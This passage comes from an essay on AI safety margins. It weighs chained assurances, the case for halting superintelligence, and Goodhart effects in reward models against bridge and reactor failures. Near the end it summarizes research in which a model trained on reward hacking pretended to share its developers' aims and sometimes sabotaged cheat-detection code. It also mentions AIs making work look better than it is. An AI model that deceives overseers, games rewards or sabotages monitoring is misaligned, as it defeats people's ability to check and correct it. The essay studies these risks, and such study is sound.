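If each of 100 steps carries an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance that none fails is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Ten developers who each renewed an assurance twice a year would reach 100 steps in five years. To keep the total risk to 1%, the risk at each step would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

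The outlook is much better if each step makes the next one safer. The table starts with a 1% risk in every case:

| Risk at each later step | Total risk after 10 steps | After 100 steps | However many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 63% | Approaches 100% |
| Falls by a hundredth of its value | 9% | 47% | 63% |
| Falls by a tenth of its value | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Halves | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

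Reducing the risk at each step isn't enough if it falls too slowly. But if the risk halves at each step, a chain of limited assurances can cover an unlimited number of steps. Nobody has measured which of these patterns AI development follows, and the risk could also rise from one step to the next.

Structural engineers avoid some of this difficulty by setting the target for a structure's whole life, such as 50 years for an ordinary building. None of the three companies sets a numerical limit in its framework on the total risk from all its future models.

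Demski also objected when Shah wrote that "we're probably fine", replying that people at MIRI tend to take this phrase as a strong sign that things are not fine. He wanted people to replace such phrases with an estimated probability or a sketch of the research that would settle the question. He wrote that reliable knowledge can't rest on a long series of arguments that things are probably fine, so people should at least count how many they allow themselves. Shah agreed that the phrase was not enough for a safety argument and said it had been an offhand remark.

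### When each system approves the next

The quantilizer shows how a chain can be worse than the table suggests. In the earlier example, one option in a million was catastrophic and the quantilizer picked from the top thousandth, so the risk per pick was at most one in a thousand. If the quantilizer picks from the same set of options every time, these risks only add up, and the total risk over 100 picks is at most 10%.

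But suppose the picks from one round become the stock for the next. The second round then starts from a risk of one in a thousand, and picking from the top thousandth again raises the bound to 1, so the guarantee is gone after two rounds. Even a quantilizer that discards only the worse half of its options doubles the bound each round and has no guarantee left by the twentieth. This is a simple version of Demski's point that repetition weakens the bound. A commenter compared it to evolution, in which no organism can change itself very much, but a species can change almost without limit over many generations.

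In another comment under Demski's essay, someone proposed that each new system should have half its predecessor's chance of catastrophe, and that the process should stop whenever it can't find an improvement. This would put the chain in the last row of the table. But the earlier systems would have to estimate the risk, and the commenter warned that one bad estimate could be catastrophic.

Developers are moving towards chains of assurance in which one AI checks the next. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that AI systems may do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and calls for very high standards of evidence in case the systems have manipulated that research. Using one AI to check the next may well reduce the risk, depending on how often a weaker system catches a stronger one's mistakes.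 But unlike an assurance based on people's own tests, which starts from the same basis each time, one based on the previous AI's judgement inherits any flaws in that judgement.

### The Francis Scott Key Bridge

This arithmetic assumes that somebody carries out each renewal. Nobody did so for Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which opened in 1977. In 1980 the *Blue Nagoya*, a container ship about 120 metres long, lost power and struck the bridge, causing only minor damage. On March 26, 2024, the *Dali*, which was 300 metres long and about ten times the size of the *Blue Nagoya*, also lost power and hit one of the main piers. The bridge collapsed, killing six men who were repairing the road.

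The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the loss of power to a loose wire on the ship. It also found that the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never calculated the risk of a collapse caused by a ship. AASHTO had published a method for this calculation in 1991, after a freighter brought down the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and killed 35 people. From 1994, designers of new bridges had to account for ship collisions, but the calculation was only recommended for existing bridges.

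The NTSB calculated the risk itself, using recent shipping traffic, and found it was almost 30 times the accepted limit for a critical bridge. That limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse per year, so the bridge's annual risk was nearly 3 in 1,000. The NTSB concluded that the owner could have learned this before the accident and taken steps to protect the bridge.

Throughout this time, inspectors kept checking the bridge's condition and its ability to carry traffic, while the load that destroyed it was growing on the water below. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing each new model carefully while its customers gave an older one more tools, access and important work. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage partly addresses this, because it depends on how much people rely on an AI as well as what the AI can do.

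The method and the shipping records had been available for decades, and the ships grew slowly and visibly. In March 2025 the NTSB listed 68 other bridges in 19 states that were built before the 1991 guidance and whose owners had no current assessment of the same risk.

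## The case that an unmet standard is a reason not to build

If no technique can keep an AI safe at every level of capability, people could relax the standard or decide not to build an AI that fails it. Surgeons without a sterile operating theatre face a similar choice. They will operate on someone who is bleeding to death but postpone a facelift. Neither operation can meet the standard, so the decision depends on how dangerous it is to go ahead and how much harm waiting would do.

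The critics' argument for dropping the guarantee depends on the premise that people can stay safe without one. Someone who rejects that premise can accept everything else the critics say and still conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

### The reactor at Bodega Head

Engineers have sometimes decided not to build. In December 1962 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) applied to build a nuclear power plant on Bodega Head, a peninsula about 50 miles north of San Francisco. The site was roughly 1,000 feet from the edge of the San Andreas fault zone. The next year, geologists found a smaller fault running through the hole PG&E had dug for the reactor. Experts at the US Geological Survey thought an earthquake might shift the ground there by up to three feet.

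PG&E proposed standing the reactor building on a bed of special sand, with a three-foot gap around it, so that the ground could move without breaking the building. In October 1964 two groups reviewed this design for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated nuclear power in the United States. An advisory committee of independent experts thought the plant would be safe enough, but the AEC's own staff objected that nobody could test the design. According to *Reactors at Faults*, a history of these early licensing disputes, the staff would not support "a pioneering construction effort based on unverified engineering principles".

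Three days after the AEC published both reports, PG&E withdrew its application, having spent $4 million on the project. The company said it was still convinced the design was safe, but would not build a plant while there was substantial doubt about public safety (PG&E, 1964).

The staff thought a large ground movement was unlikely, and they hadn't shown that the plant was dangerous. But they expected PG&E to show that the plant was safe, and PG&E couldn't do that with an untested design. Advocates of a halt to AI development want to put the same burden of proof on AI companies.

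But the staff were rejecting one site, and they were willing to license reactors elsewhere. An earlier staff report, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Bodega Head Nuclear Power Plant Seismic Considerations* (1964), had leaned towards approval. It noted that nobody can test any finished nuclear plant against an earthquake, and that the AEC had accepted this uncertainty at other sites. It also asked whether a reactor belonged beside an active fault if PG&E could put it somewhere safer. PG&E could, and it had already arranged enough generating capacity for the next several years, so withdrawing cost it fairly little. (It later got permits for two reactors at Diablo Canyon, further down the coast, where geologists then found a large fault zone about two miles offshore.)

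The case also ended without a ruling. The trade magazine Electrical World complained in an editorial that the industry deserved a clear technical answer from its best experts. The editorial is filed with a letter from Doan (1964), the AEC's head of reactor licensing. In a draft reply, the AEC said that some safety problems depend on judgement and that competent experts can reasonably disagree about them.

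### What would end a halt

People who want to stop work on superintelligence differ on what would justify resuming it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" or the present understanding of AI. They propose a treaty to shut down "any and all AI research and development that could result in superintelligence", as quoted in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). Because their prediction is about today's techniques and understanding, they could accept a superintelligence built with far better ones.

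In its 2025 statement, which both men reviewed, MIRI says that work toward superintelligence should not resume until, at a minimum, there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. MIRI thinks reaching that consensus could easily take several generations of researchers.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, which is less than some widely available models needed in 2025, and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. People could keep using existing AIs, and companies could still develop AI for specific jobs such as driving. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the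 restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they take on and experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sets the strictest standard. His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, and that anything less than 100% safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He puts the burden of proof on those who say control is possible. If he is right, no superintelligence could meet his standard, but his recommendations are much milder than a permanent ban. He suggests considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, and combining many narrow AIs instead of building one general one. He also wants more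 money for safety research, because it can make AI safer even if not completely safe. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with his claim that partial safety doesn't exist where extinction is possible. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* draws a harsher conclusion from his paper, that no effort to make general AI safe will succeed.

The Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, has the widest support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*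 quotes the preamble, which describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it.

The Statement does not define "safely" or say how many scientists make a consensus, and its signatories interpret it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the Statement only demands adequate safety measures and isn't a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is a much higher standard.

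Apart from Yampolskiy, and perhaps Bengio, none of these people requires a guarantee at every level of capability before development resumes. Scientists could reach a consensus that one particular design is safe up to a stated level. Showing that an unlimited guarantee is impossible therefore does little to weaken the case for a halt, because most of its advocates are asking for something that might one day exist. Bodega Head illustrates a different weakness in their standard. Good experts may still disagree when a design is probably sound, so waiting for consensus could delay a safe system for a long time, and experts who do agree could still be wrong.

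### Licensing by acceptable probability

Critics of a halt can point out that governments license other dangerous industries without demanding certainty. In the 1960s the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote in their draft earthquake rules that "some risk, however small, must be implicitly accepted". They didn't know how small. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had guessed that a reactor's yearly chance of a major accident was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The worst accident they considered would kill 3,400 people. The AEC went on licensing reactors despite this ten-thousandfold uncertainty because even the highest estimate was low.

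Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence fails this kind of test too. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Governments routinely demand strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

By the Brookhaven figures, a reactor running for 40 years would cause 1.4 deaths on average, assuming the highest accident rate and the worst death toll. For a superintelligence to have the same expected death toll, its chance of killing all 8.3 billion people would have to be about 1 in 6 billion. Superintelligence might bring far greater benefits than a power station, which could justify more risk, but the benefits would have to be enormous to justify going from 1 in 6 billion to 1 in 10.

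The 10% figure comes from asking people, so it is much less solid than an accident rate. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Kraus thinks such confidence is premature, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or how people will respond before then. But he adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

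Yudkowsky doesn't object to a standard of acceptable probability, and his limit of just under 50% is far looser than that of his colleagues at MIRI, who now call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look because they compare the risk with different alternatives. His limit was for an AI that would stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one, so even a risk that high might have been an improvement. Under the treaty, nobody would build one, so a 10% risk looks terrible by comparison.

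### Stopping everyone

If only careful developers stop, careless ones will build superintelligence instead. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. Advocates of a halt agree that stopping voluntarily isn't enough and conclude that the halt must cover everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would therefore allow sanctions and, if those failed, stronger measures to disrupt a country's AI development. They concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

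A worldwide limit on computing power would not last by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three every year. After $t$ years, an AI that once needed $10^{24}$ operations would need only

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^t}$$

This falls below $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, so people would then no longer need permission to train an AI that the treaty had originally banned. The paper therefore proposes banning research that makes training more efficient, although it describes restricting research as normally a bad idea. This ban would make a halt much more burdensome. It would also make the halt harder to enforce, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check what researchers are working on.

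MIRI also argues that winning the race would be worthless, because whoever builds a superintelligence with today's methods won't control it. This argument is strong if catastrophe is nearly certain whoever builds it. But if a careful developer would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless one 50%, people would have some reason to prefer that the careful developer build it first, provided that this stopped the careless one from building it too.

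### The cost of waiting

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has drawbacks. It would deprive people of useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think racing to superintelligence is worse when all of these are weighed together, and also more likely to concentrate power in a few hands.

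The largest cost may be in lives. Roughly 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence might find cures for many of the diseases that kill them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safe one would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A 20-year halt would then cost 200 million lives. Let $p$ be the chance of extinction if people build it now, and $q$ the chance if they wait 20 years. Waiting leads to fewer expected deaths if

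$$(p - q) \times 8.3 \text{ billion} > 200 \text{ million}$$

The halt would therefore have to reduce the risk by at least 2.4 percentage points. A five-year halt would cost 50 million lives and would have to reduce it by only 0.6 points. The table shows some possible results of a 20-year halt, and all its inputs are invented except the world's population:

| Situation | Risk now | Risk after waiting | Deaths in a catastrophe | Expected deaths if built now | Expected deaths if people wait |
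|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting makes AI much safer | 10% | 2% | 8.3 billion | 830 million | 366 million |
| The risk is already low | 2% | 1% | 8.3 billion | 166 million | 283 million |
| Researchers learn little by waiting | 10% | 9% | 8.3 billion | 830 million | 947 million |
| People can recover from a catastrophe | 10% | 2% | 10 million | 1 million | 200 million |

Waiting is better only in the first case. A temporary halt is justified only if the risk is high and the halt gives researchers time to learn something that lowers it. The last row describes a situation like that of bridge engineers, who can investigate a collapse and build a better bridge.

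The comparison counts only people alive today and those who die during the halt. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, while a halt would only delay the benefits for them. Anyone who gives weight to future people should therefore accept a longer halt for a smaller reduction in risk.

A halt is worth less if someone breaks it. In the first case, suppose a careless rival might build a superintelligence as soon as the halt began, that doing so would carry a 20% chance of extinction, and that building now would have prevented the rival from building theirs. Waiting would then be better only if the chance of such a breach were below about 36%. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and expect that world leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against that of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

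An estimate of expected deaths also leaves out who makes the decision. A patient may accept a risky operation, but a surgeon has no right to perform it without consent, even if the odds are good. So the Statement's demand for public buy-in would still matter if the risk were low enough to favour building. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current, largely unregulated development.

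## Whether misalignment is an outside load or a design mistake

A bridge with no design mistakes can still fall under a heavy enough load. If misalignment is like that load, no technique can withstand an unlimited amount of it, and the critics are right that AI developers need to state a limit. But if misalignment is a mistake in how people build an AI, they may be able to remove it, and an AI without the mistake might stay safe however capable it becomes.

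### Christiano's bridge and his software

Christiano has different intuitions about bridges and AI. In the comments under his 2021 essay on research methodology, he considered whether people should be able to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case. His gut reaction was "why would that be possible?" But if he wrote some code and it started searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would think that "something has gone extremely wrong in a way that feels preventable".

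He compared this to unzipping a malicious file that makes a computer record everything its owner types and send it to a stranger. Programmers should be able to prevent this by writing the unzipping program correctly, whatever mathematicians later discover about compression.

The essay originally described egregious misalignment as extreme and somewhat strange. One reader replied that it seemed natural, since an AI with almost any goal has reasons to resist correction. Another called the description bizarre, arguing that any simple training scheme people could write down today would produce this failure by default, and worried that newcomers would think developers had to add unusual code to make an AI dangerous. Christiano changed the wording. He agreed that the failure is in some sense the default, just as insecure software is, but he thought it differs so clearly from what developers want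 that they can hope to exclude it even in the worst case.

He didn't think many failures were like this. For example, he expected it to be hard to stop an AI from ever breaking a law, although some grossly negligent law-breaking might be as avoidable as egregious misalignment. So even if he is right, developers could remove only the worst kind of misbehaviour this way.

A third reader pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse immediately, but it is safe to bet that a real bridge will stand, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Similarly, even if most possible AIs with large goals are dangerous, it doesn't follow that developers will build a dangerous one. The reply was that the bet on bridges relies on someone being able to sketch one that stays up, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. Someone else added that bridges collapsed quite often for thousands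 of years before engineers had seen enough of them to develop exact models.

The reply is a good reason not to trust today's methods, but it doesn't show that misalignment is an outside load. A problem can be the default outcome and still be preventable. Sailors on long voyages died of scurvy for centuries before anyone understood that fresh fruit prevented it.

One reader thought "preventable" was too weak a word, since the death of someone who pulls the pin from a grenade and sits on it is also preventable. Christiano answered that he meant preventable by some means other than not running AI at all, and that this intuition didn't seem to depend on how the empirical facts turn out. The reader then suggested a sharper distinction, using the example of a bridge, which will fail under a heavy enough load however well people build it. Putting your head in a lion's mouth is different because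 an elite circus trainer can do it and survive, so skill can prevent the harm without avoiding the act. This fits Christiano's answer, but his view is still only an intuition, and in the essay he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%.

### A limit that doesn't depend on capability

Let $m$ be the chance that an AI still contains the mistake after its developers have done all they can to remove it. Let $h(c)$ be the chance that an AI with the mistake causes a catastrophe at capability $c$. If an AI without the mistake never causes one, then

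$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid c) = m\,h(c) \le m$$

Suppose $m$, the probability of a design mistake, is 2%. A weak AI with the mistake might have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 0.1%. A superintelligence with the mistake might be certain to cause one, which makes the overall risk 2%. The risk rises with capability but never exceeds 2%. If people accept a 2% risk, they have a guarantee that holds at every level of capability, without building anything of unlimited strength.

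If misalignment is like an outside load, safeguards have to keep getting stronger as AIs become more capable. Otherwise, an AI will eventually be capable enough to get through them.

The formula's weak point is that it treats $m$ as the same at every level. When a programmer fixes an unzipping program, the same corrected code can run on every faster computer. But AI developers train a new network for each generation, so the mistake could return each time, and a more capable AI might hide it better. Christiano is therefore looking for a training method that doesn't produce the mistake, rather than a way to repair one network.

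Demski suspects that this mistake is hard to remove permanently. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he says he doesn't expect anyone to write down a single measure that they would be happy for an AI to optimize, or to define perfectly how to learn such a measure, or how to learn to learn one. Each time researchers have met this problem, they have been tempted to move it up a level, where it appears again. Demski would like a theory that deals with all the levels together.

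Shah raised a different difficulty when he discussed Christiano's essay in his newsletter. Training may produce a rule that works in every situation the developers considered but fails in one they missed, such as the arrival of COVID-19. He thought a critic could tell this story about any technique. Christiano answered that the story is incomplete without an explanation of why the failure kills people. A pandemic might confuse an AI into ordering the wrong supplies, but an AI that sees the pandemic as a good moment to seize power must already have been working against people. Unfamiliar situations are an outside load even on a well-made AI, so developers need ordinary margins for them whatever they think about egregious misalignment.

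### The aim of not building an adversary

Shah made a similar point to Demski, writing that "the goal is not to build adversarial optimizers in the first place". The builder of a safe has to assume that burglars exist, but AI developers build the optimizer themselves, so they can try to build one that isn't adversarial.

Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary paranoia, in which designers imagine attacks and block each one, from a security mindset, in which they look for a design whose safety rests on a few simple assumptions. Shah wasn't convinced that alignment needs a security mindset. As far as he could tell, the argument for it consisted of a few fictional parables. A list of disasters that a security mindset could have prevented wouldn't persuade him unless it accounted for how people had picked the examples. He also thought that no design could be perfectly cautious, because developers always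 have to specify something, even if only code, and could specify it wrongly.

Christiano had much the same doubt about comparing alignment with cryptography. He thought alignment was more about not introducing an adversary, and he wasn't sure this would be difficult in the same way. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, also argues that training an AI involves no counterpart to the adversaries in computer security. As Shlegeris's distinction shows, these arguments apply best to the training process, which isn't aimed at producing a dangerous AI. They are less reassuring if training produces one anyway.

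Demski's answer didn't depend on an adversary, because developers can underestimate an AI that isn't trying to mislead them. His example of misjudged capability was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It could imitate many different people moderately well, which no single person can do, so he thought it must be smarter than it seemed. He called this "playing dumb", but GPT-3 didn't need a motive to hide anything, because OpenAI had trained it to predict text, and people write a lot of text that isn't very clever.

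### Why the shared aim doesn't settle the margin

Yudkowsky agrees with Shah and Christiano about the aim, since under his omnipotence test a search for ways to do harm is a bug even in a weak AI. But he and Shah draw very different conclusions about margins because they disagree about how likely developers are to succeed and whether developers would notice a failure.

Shah expects developers to catch most serious mistakes during training and testing. Some optimists also expect them to learn from the failures they miss, as bridge builders do after a collapse, because they don't think any one new model could gain a decisive advantage. When developers have many chances to correct a mistake, a moderate margin is useful even if nobody can explain how to avoid the mistake completely.

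Christiano is one of the best-known advocates of designing for the worst case, yet most of his optimism had other sources. He thought his hopes for new alignment techniques might account for 25–50% of the total alignment risk. He disagreed with more pessimistic researchers more because he thought "winging it" was much more likely to work for long enough. By then, he expected, early AI systems would have completely changed the situation.

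One researcher used the example of building a bridge to the moon to show how safety research can miss the point. The moon moves relative to the Earth, so no metal is strong enough to make the bridge work as a single object, even though stronger metal would let the builders make a taller tower and appear to make progress. A larger safety factor won't help if today's alignment methods have a flaw of this kind, but careful inspection and some spare strength might help if the flaw is more like a crack in a pillar.

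Developers can also apply a margin to the search for mistakes. In the earlier example, discarding every AI that failed the tests cut the share of misaligned ones from 10% to about 1%. A second set of tests that was equally good and independent would cut it to about 0.1%. But if the second set missed the same AIs as the first, the share would stay at about 1%. Extra tests therefore help only if they catch misaligned AIs that the earlier tests missed, which is hard to check when nobody knows exactly what the mistake looks like.

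### How optimization finds a mistake without ill will

A small error in an AI's instructions can matter even if the AI doesn't want to harm anyone. Linear programming finds its best answers at the corners of the permitted region because, from any point inside, the program can raise the score until it reaches a limit.

Suppose a paint factory can make 10 tonnes a day and earns £3,000 a tonne on gloss and £2,000 on matt. Gloss gives off fumes, and the safe limit is 5 tonnes of gloss a day, but somebody typed 6. If the manager chose at random among the mixtures this mistaken limit allows, the factory would exceed the safe limit about one day in nine. A program that maximizes profit would exceed it every day, by making 6 tonnes of gloss and 4 of matt. The program doesn't take fumes into account. It chooses 6 tonnes because gloss is more profitable and the mistaken limit prevents it from making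 more. If matt were more profitable, the program would make only matt, and the typing error would do no harm.

Goodhart's law is a more general version of this problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government uses them to control the economy. People now usually take the law to mean that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

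Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes an apparent example. AIs seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially on tasks that are hard to check. Having a second copy of the AI review the work can help, but this also has systematic limits. The account is based on people's experience using these systems rather than on a measurement.

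How much damage the law does depends on the errors in the measure. Suppose an AI compares several options and picks the one with the highest score, where each score is the option's true value plus an unrelated error. True values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one case, the errors follow the same bell curve. In the other, the chance that an error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1, so most errors are small but a few are enormous. The table shows the average true value of the option the AI picks:

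| Options compared | Errors follow a bell curve | A few errors are enormous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 0.04 |

With bell-curve errors, about half of the winning option's score reflects its real value, and a longer search keeps finding better options. With the other errors, a longer search eventually finds options that win only because of their errors. After a million comparisons, the winner scores about 135 on average but is hardly better than an option picked at random. Developers who tested the AI on ten options at a time would see no difference between the two cases.

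Shah suspected that people at MIRI disliked the word "probably" because of this kind of amplification, which makes a system either right or badly wrong once there is enough optimization. He could see the point for an arbitrarily powerful superintelligence, but thought it was basically wrong for an AI whose optimization isn't ridiculously far beyond a human's. The table supports both views, although it can't show how many options correspond to a human level of search.

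### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as in the right-hand column. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what such errors do to a common way of training chatbots. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then train the chatbot to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

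$$D = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the chance that the original model gives answer $a$, and $\pi(a)$ is the chance that the trained one does.

The penalty can be weak. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, one answer in a trillion has an error above 10,000. Suppose the trained chatbot gives such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, but $D$ is only about 0.02. If those answers instead had errors above 10 million, the average score would rise by at least 10,000, and $D$ would still be only about 0.04. If the errors followed the bell curve, raising the average error by just 10 would require a $D$ of at least 50.

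Kwa and his co-authors proved a general version of this. They assumed the score is true value plus error, and that the two are independent in the original model's answers. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some chatbots can reach any average score with a tiny penalty while being no more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best chatbot become as useful as the possible answers allow.

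The word "catastrophic" in the title is a bit misleading, because the theorem describes wasted optimization, not a disaster. Independence is also a strong assumption. For example, the most valuable answers may be the hardest to judge, and the outcome could then be better or worse. When the researchers measured existing reward models, they found errors consistent with light tails, but they warned that future sources of reward might differ, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. The result therefore identifies one way a safeguard that works today could fail, but doesn't show that it will.

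El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang (2024) extend the result in *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and show that the tail of the error distribution helps determine which form applies.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2025) found a more hopeful result in *Correlated Proxies*. They propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which reacts much more strongly when a very rare behaviour becomes common. In the single-answer case, the average score that a chatbot can gain from errors is at most

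$$\sigma \sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \chi^2 = \sum_a \frac{\left(\pi(a) - \pi_0(a)\right)^2}{\pi_0(a)}$$

and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors in the original model's answers. For the chatbot that gave one answer in a thousand with an error above 10,000, $\chi^2$ is about a million, so a penalty that hardly noticed the change under the KL divergence would now be huge. The bound holds however hard the AI searches, provided that $\sigma$ is finite. But it works by keeping the AI close to a model that people already trust, which also limits how far training can improve it.

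### When a mistake creates an adversary

The distinction between an outside load and a design mistake is less clear if a mistake in the reward can produce an AI that works against its developers. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* warns that this can happen when AIs learn to cheat in the environments companies actually use to train them.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave as if it had ill will toward its developers, though nobody had rewarded this. It pretended to share their aims, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating.

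The researchers then changed the instructions during training to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This supports Christiano's intuition that developers can remove such a failure at its source, since a small change to training prevented most of it. But some misbehaviour remained, and it could do more damage in a more capable AI.

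## Whether the load grows faster than the safeguards

As bridges get longer, their own weight replaces traffic as most of the load, so engineers who lengthen or thicken a very long bridge also increase the load on it. Similarly, if the improvements that make an AI system more capable also make it harder to keep safe, a safety margin chosen today will shrink unless the safeguards improve at least as fast as the difficulty grows.

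### Structures that make their own load

Galileo explained in 1638 why a large structure is weaker for its size than a small one of the same shape. If engineers double every dimension of a bridge, its weight rises eightfold, but the cross-section of each member, which determines how much force it can carry, rises only fourfold. Multiplying every dimension by $k$ therefore changes the force on each square centimetre by

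$$\frac{k^3}{k^2} = k$$

This is the square-cube law. If a bridge's own weight takes up a tenth of its strength, a copy ten times as large in every dimension can barely hold itself up and has no strength left for traffic. Extra thickness doesn't always help. A hanging steel rod that breaks at 400 newtons per square millimetre will snap under its own weight at a length of about 5 km, however thick it is, because thickening it increases its weight and strength in the same proportion.

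The law limits a given shape in a given material. Engineers have passed each limit by changing the design, and suspension bridges can now span more than two kilometres. This is encouraging for people who want to renew safety assurances step by step, provided somebody recalculates the load at each step.

In 1900 Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer for a bridge over the St Lawrence near Quebec City, lengthened its main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. Enlarging every dimension of a bridge by that proportion would make it about 42% heavier. The designers underestimated the new bridge's weight and didn't revise their estimate as they drew up the details. By 1906, with much of the steel already made, it was clear that the bridge would weigh about 73 million pounds, not the 62 million they had assumed. Cooper calculated that the extra weight raised the stresses by 7–10% and let construction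 continue.

In August 1907 inspectors found that a bend in one of the large lower members near a pier had grown to more than two inches. Cooper telegraphed the construction company to add no more load, but the order never reached the men on the bridge. The bridge fell that afternoon, August 29, killing 75 of them. The Royal Commission that investigated blamed the defective design of the lower members. It also found that the error in the weight had hastened the collapse and was large enough to condemn the bridge even if those members had been sound. The replacement has the same 1,800-foot span and still carries trains, so engineers who got the weight right could build the longer span.

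The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State failed for a different reason. It opened in July 1940 with a span of 2,800 feet and a deck only 39 feet wide. On November 7, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist, and about an hour later the main span fell. The designers had allowed for a much stronger steady wind, and the official investigators agreed that the bridge could have withstood one. They blamed the collapse on its extreme flexibility.

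Later work explained the twisting. As the deck moved, it changed the flow of air around it, and the air then pushed the deck further in the direction it was already going. A simplified equation for a movement $x$ is

$$m\ddot{x} + (c - a)\dot{x} + kx = 0$$

where $m$ is the mass, $k$ the stiffness, $c$ the friction that damps the motion, and $a$ the push from the air, which grows with the wind. While $c$ is larger than $a$, the motion dies away. Once $a$ is larger, every swing is bigger than the last. If each swing grew by 2%, the motion would double every 35 swings, or about every three minutes at Tacoma's rate of 12 twists a minute. In this model, a deck able to survive twice as much twisting would have lasted three minutes longer. The replacement bridge has deep open trusses and gratings that let the air through, so its designers dealt with the feedback itself.

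### A margin under growth

Suppose a structure has an average strength of 200 and carries an average load of 100, with standard deviations of 20 and 16. Its reliability index (the average margin in standard deviations) is

$$\frac{200 - 100}{\sqrt{20^2 + 16^2}} \approx 3.9$$

and its chance of failure is about 1 in 20,000. If the average load rises to 150 and nothing else changes, the index falls to about 1.95 and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 40. The load has grown by half, but failure is 500 times as likely.

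Strengthening the structure at the same time may prevent this, depending on how fast each side grows. The table starts from the same structure and lets the uncertainties grow in proportion to the averages:

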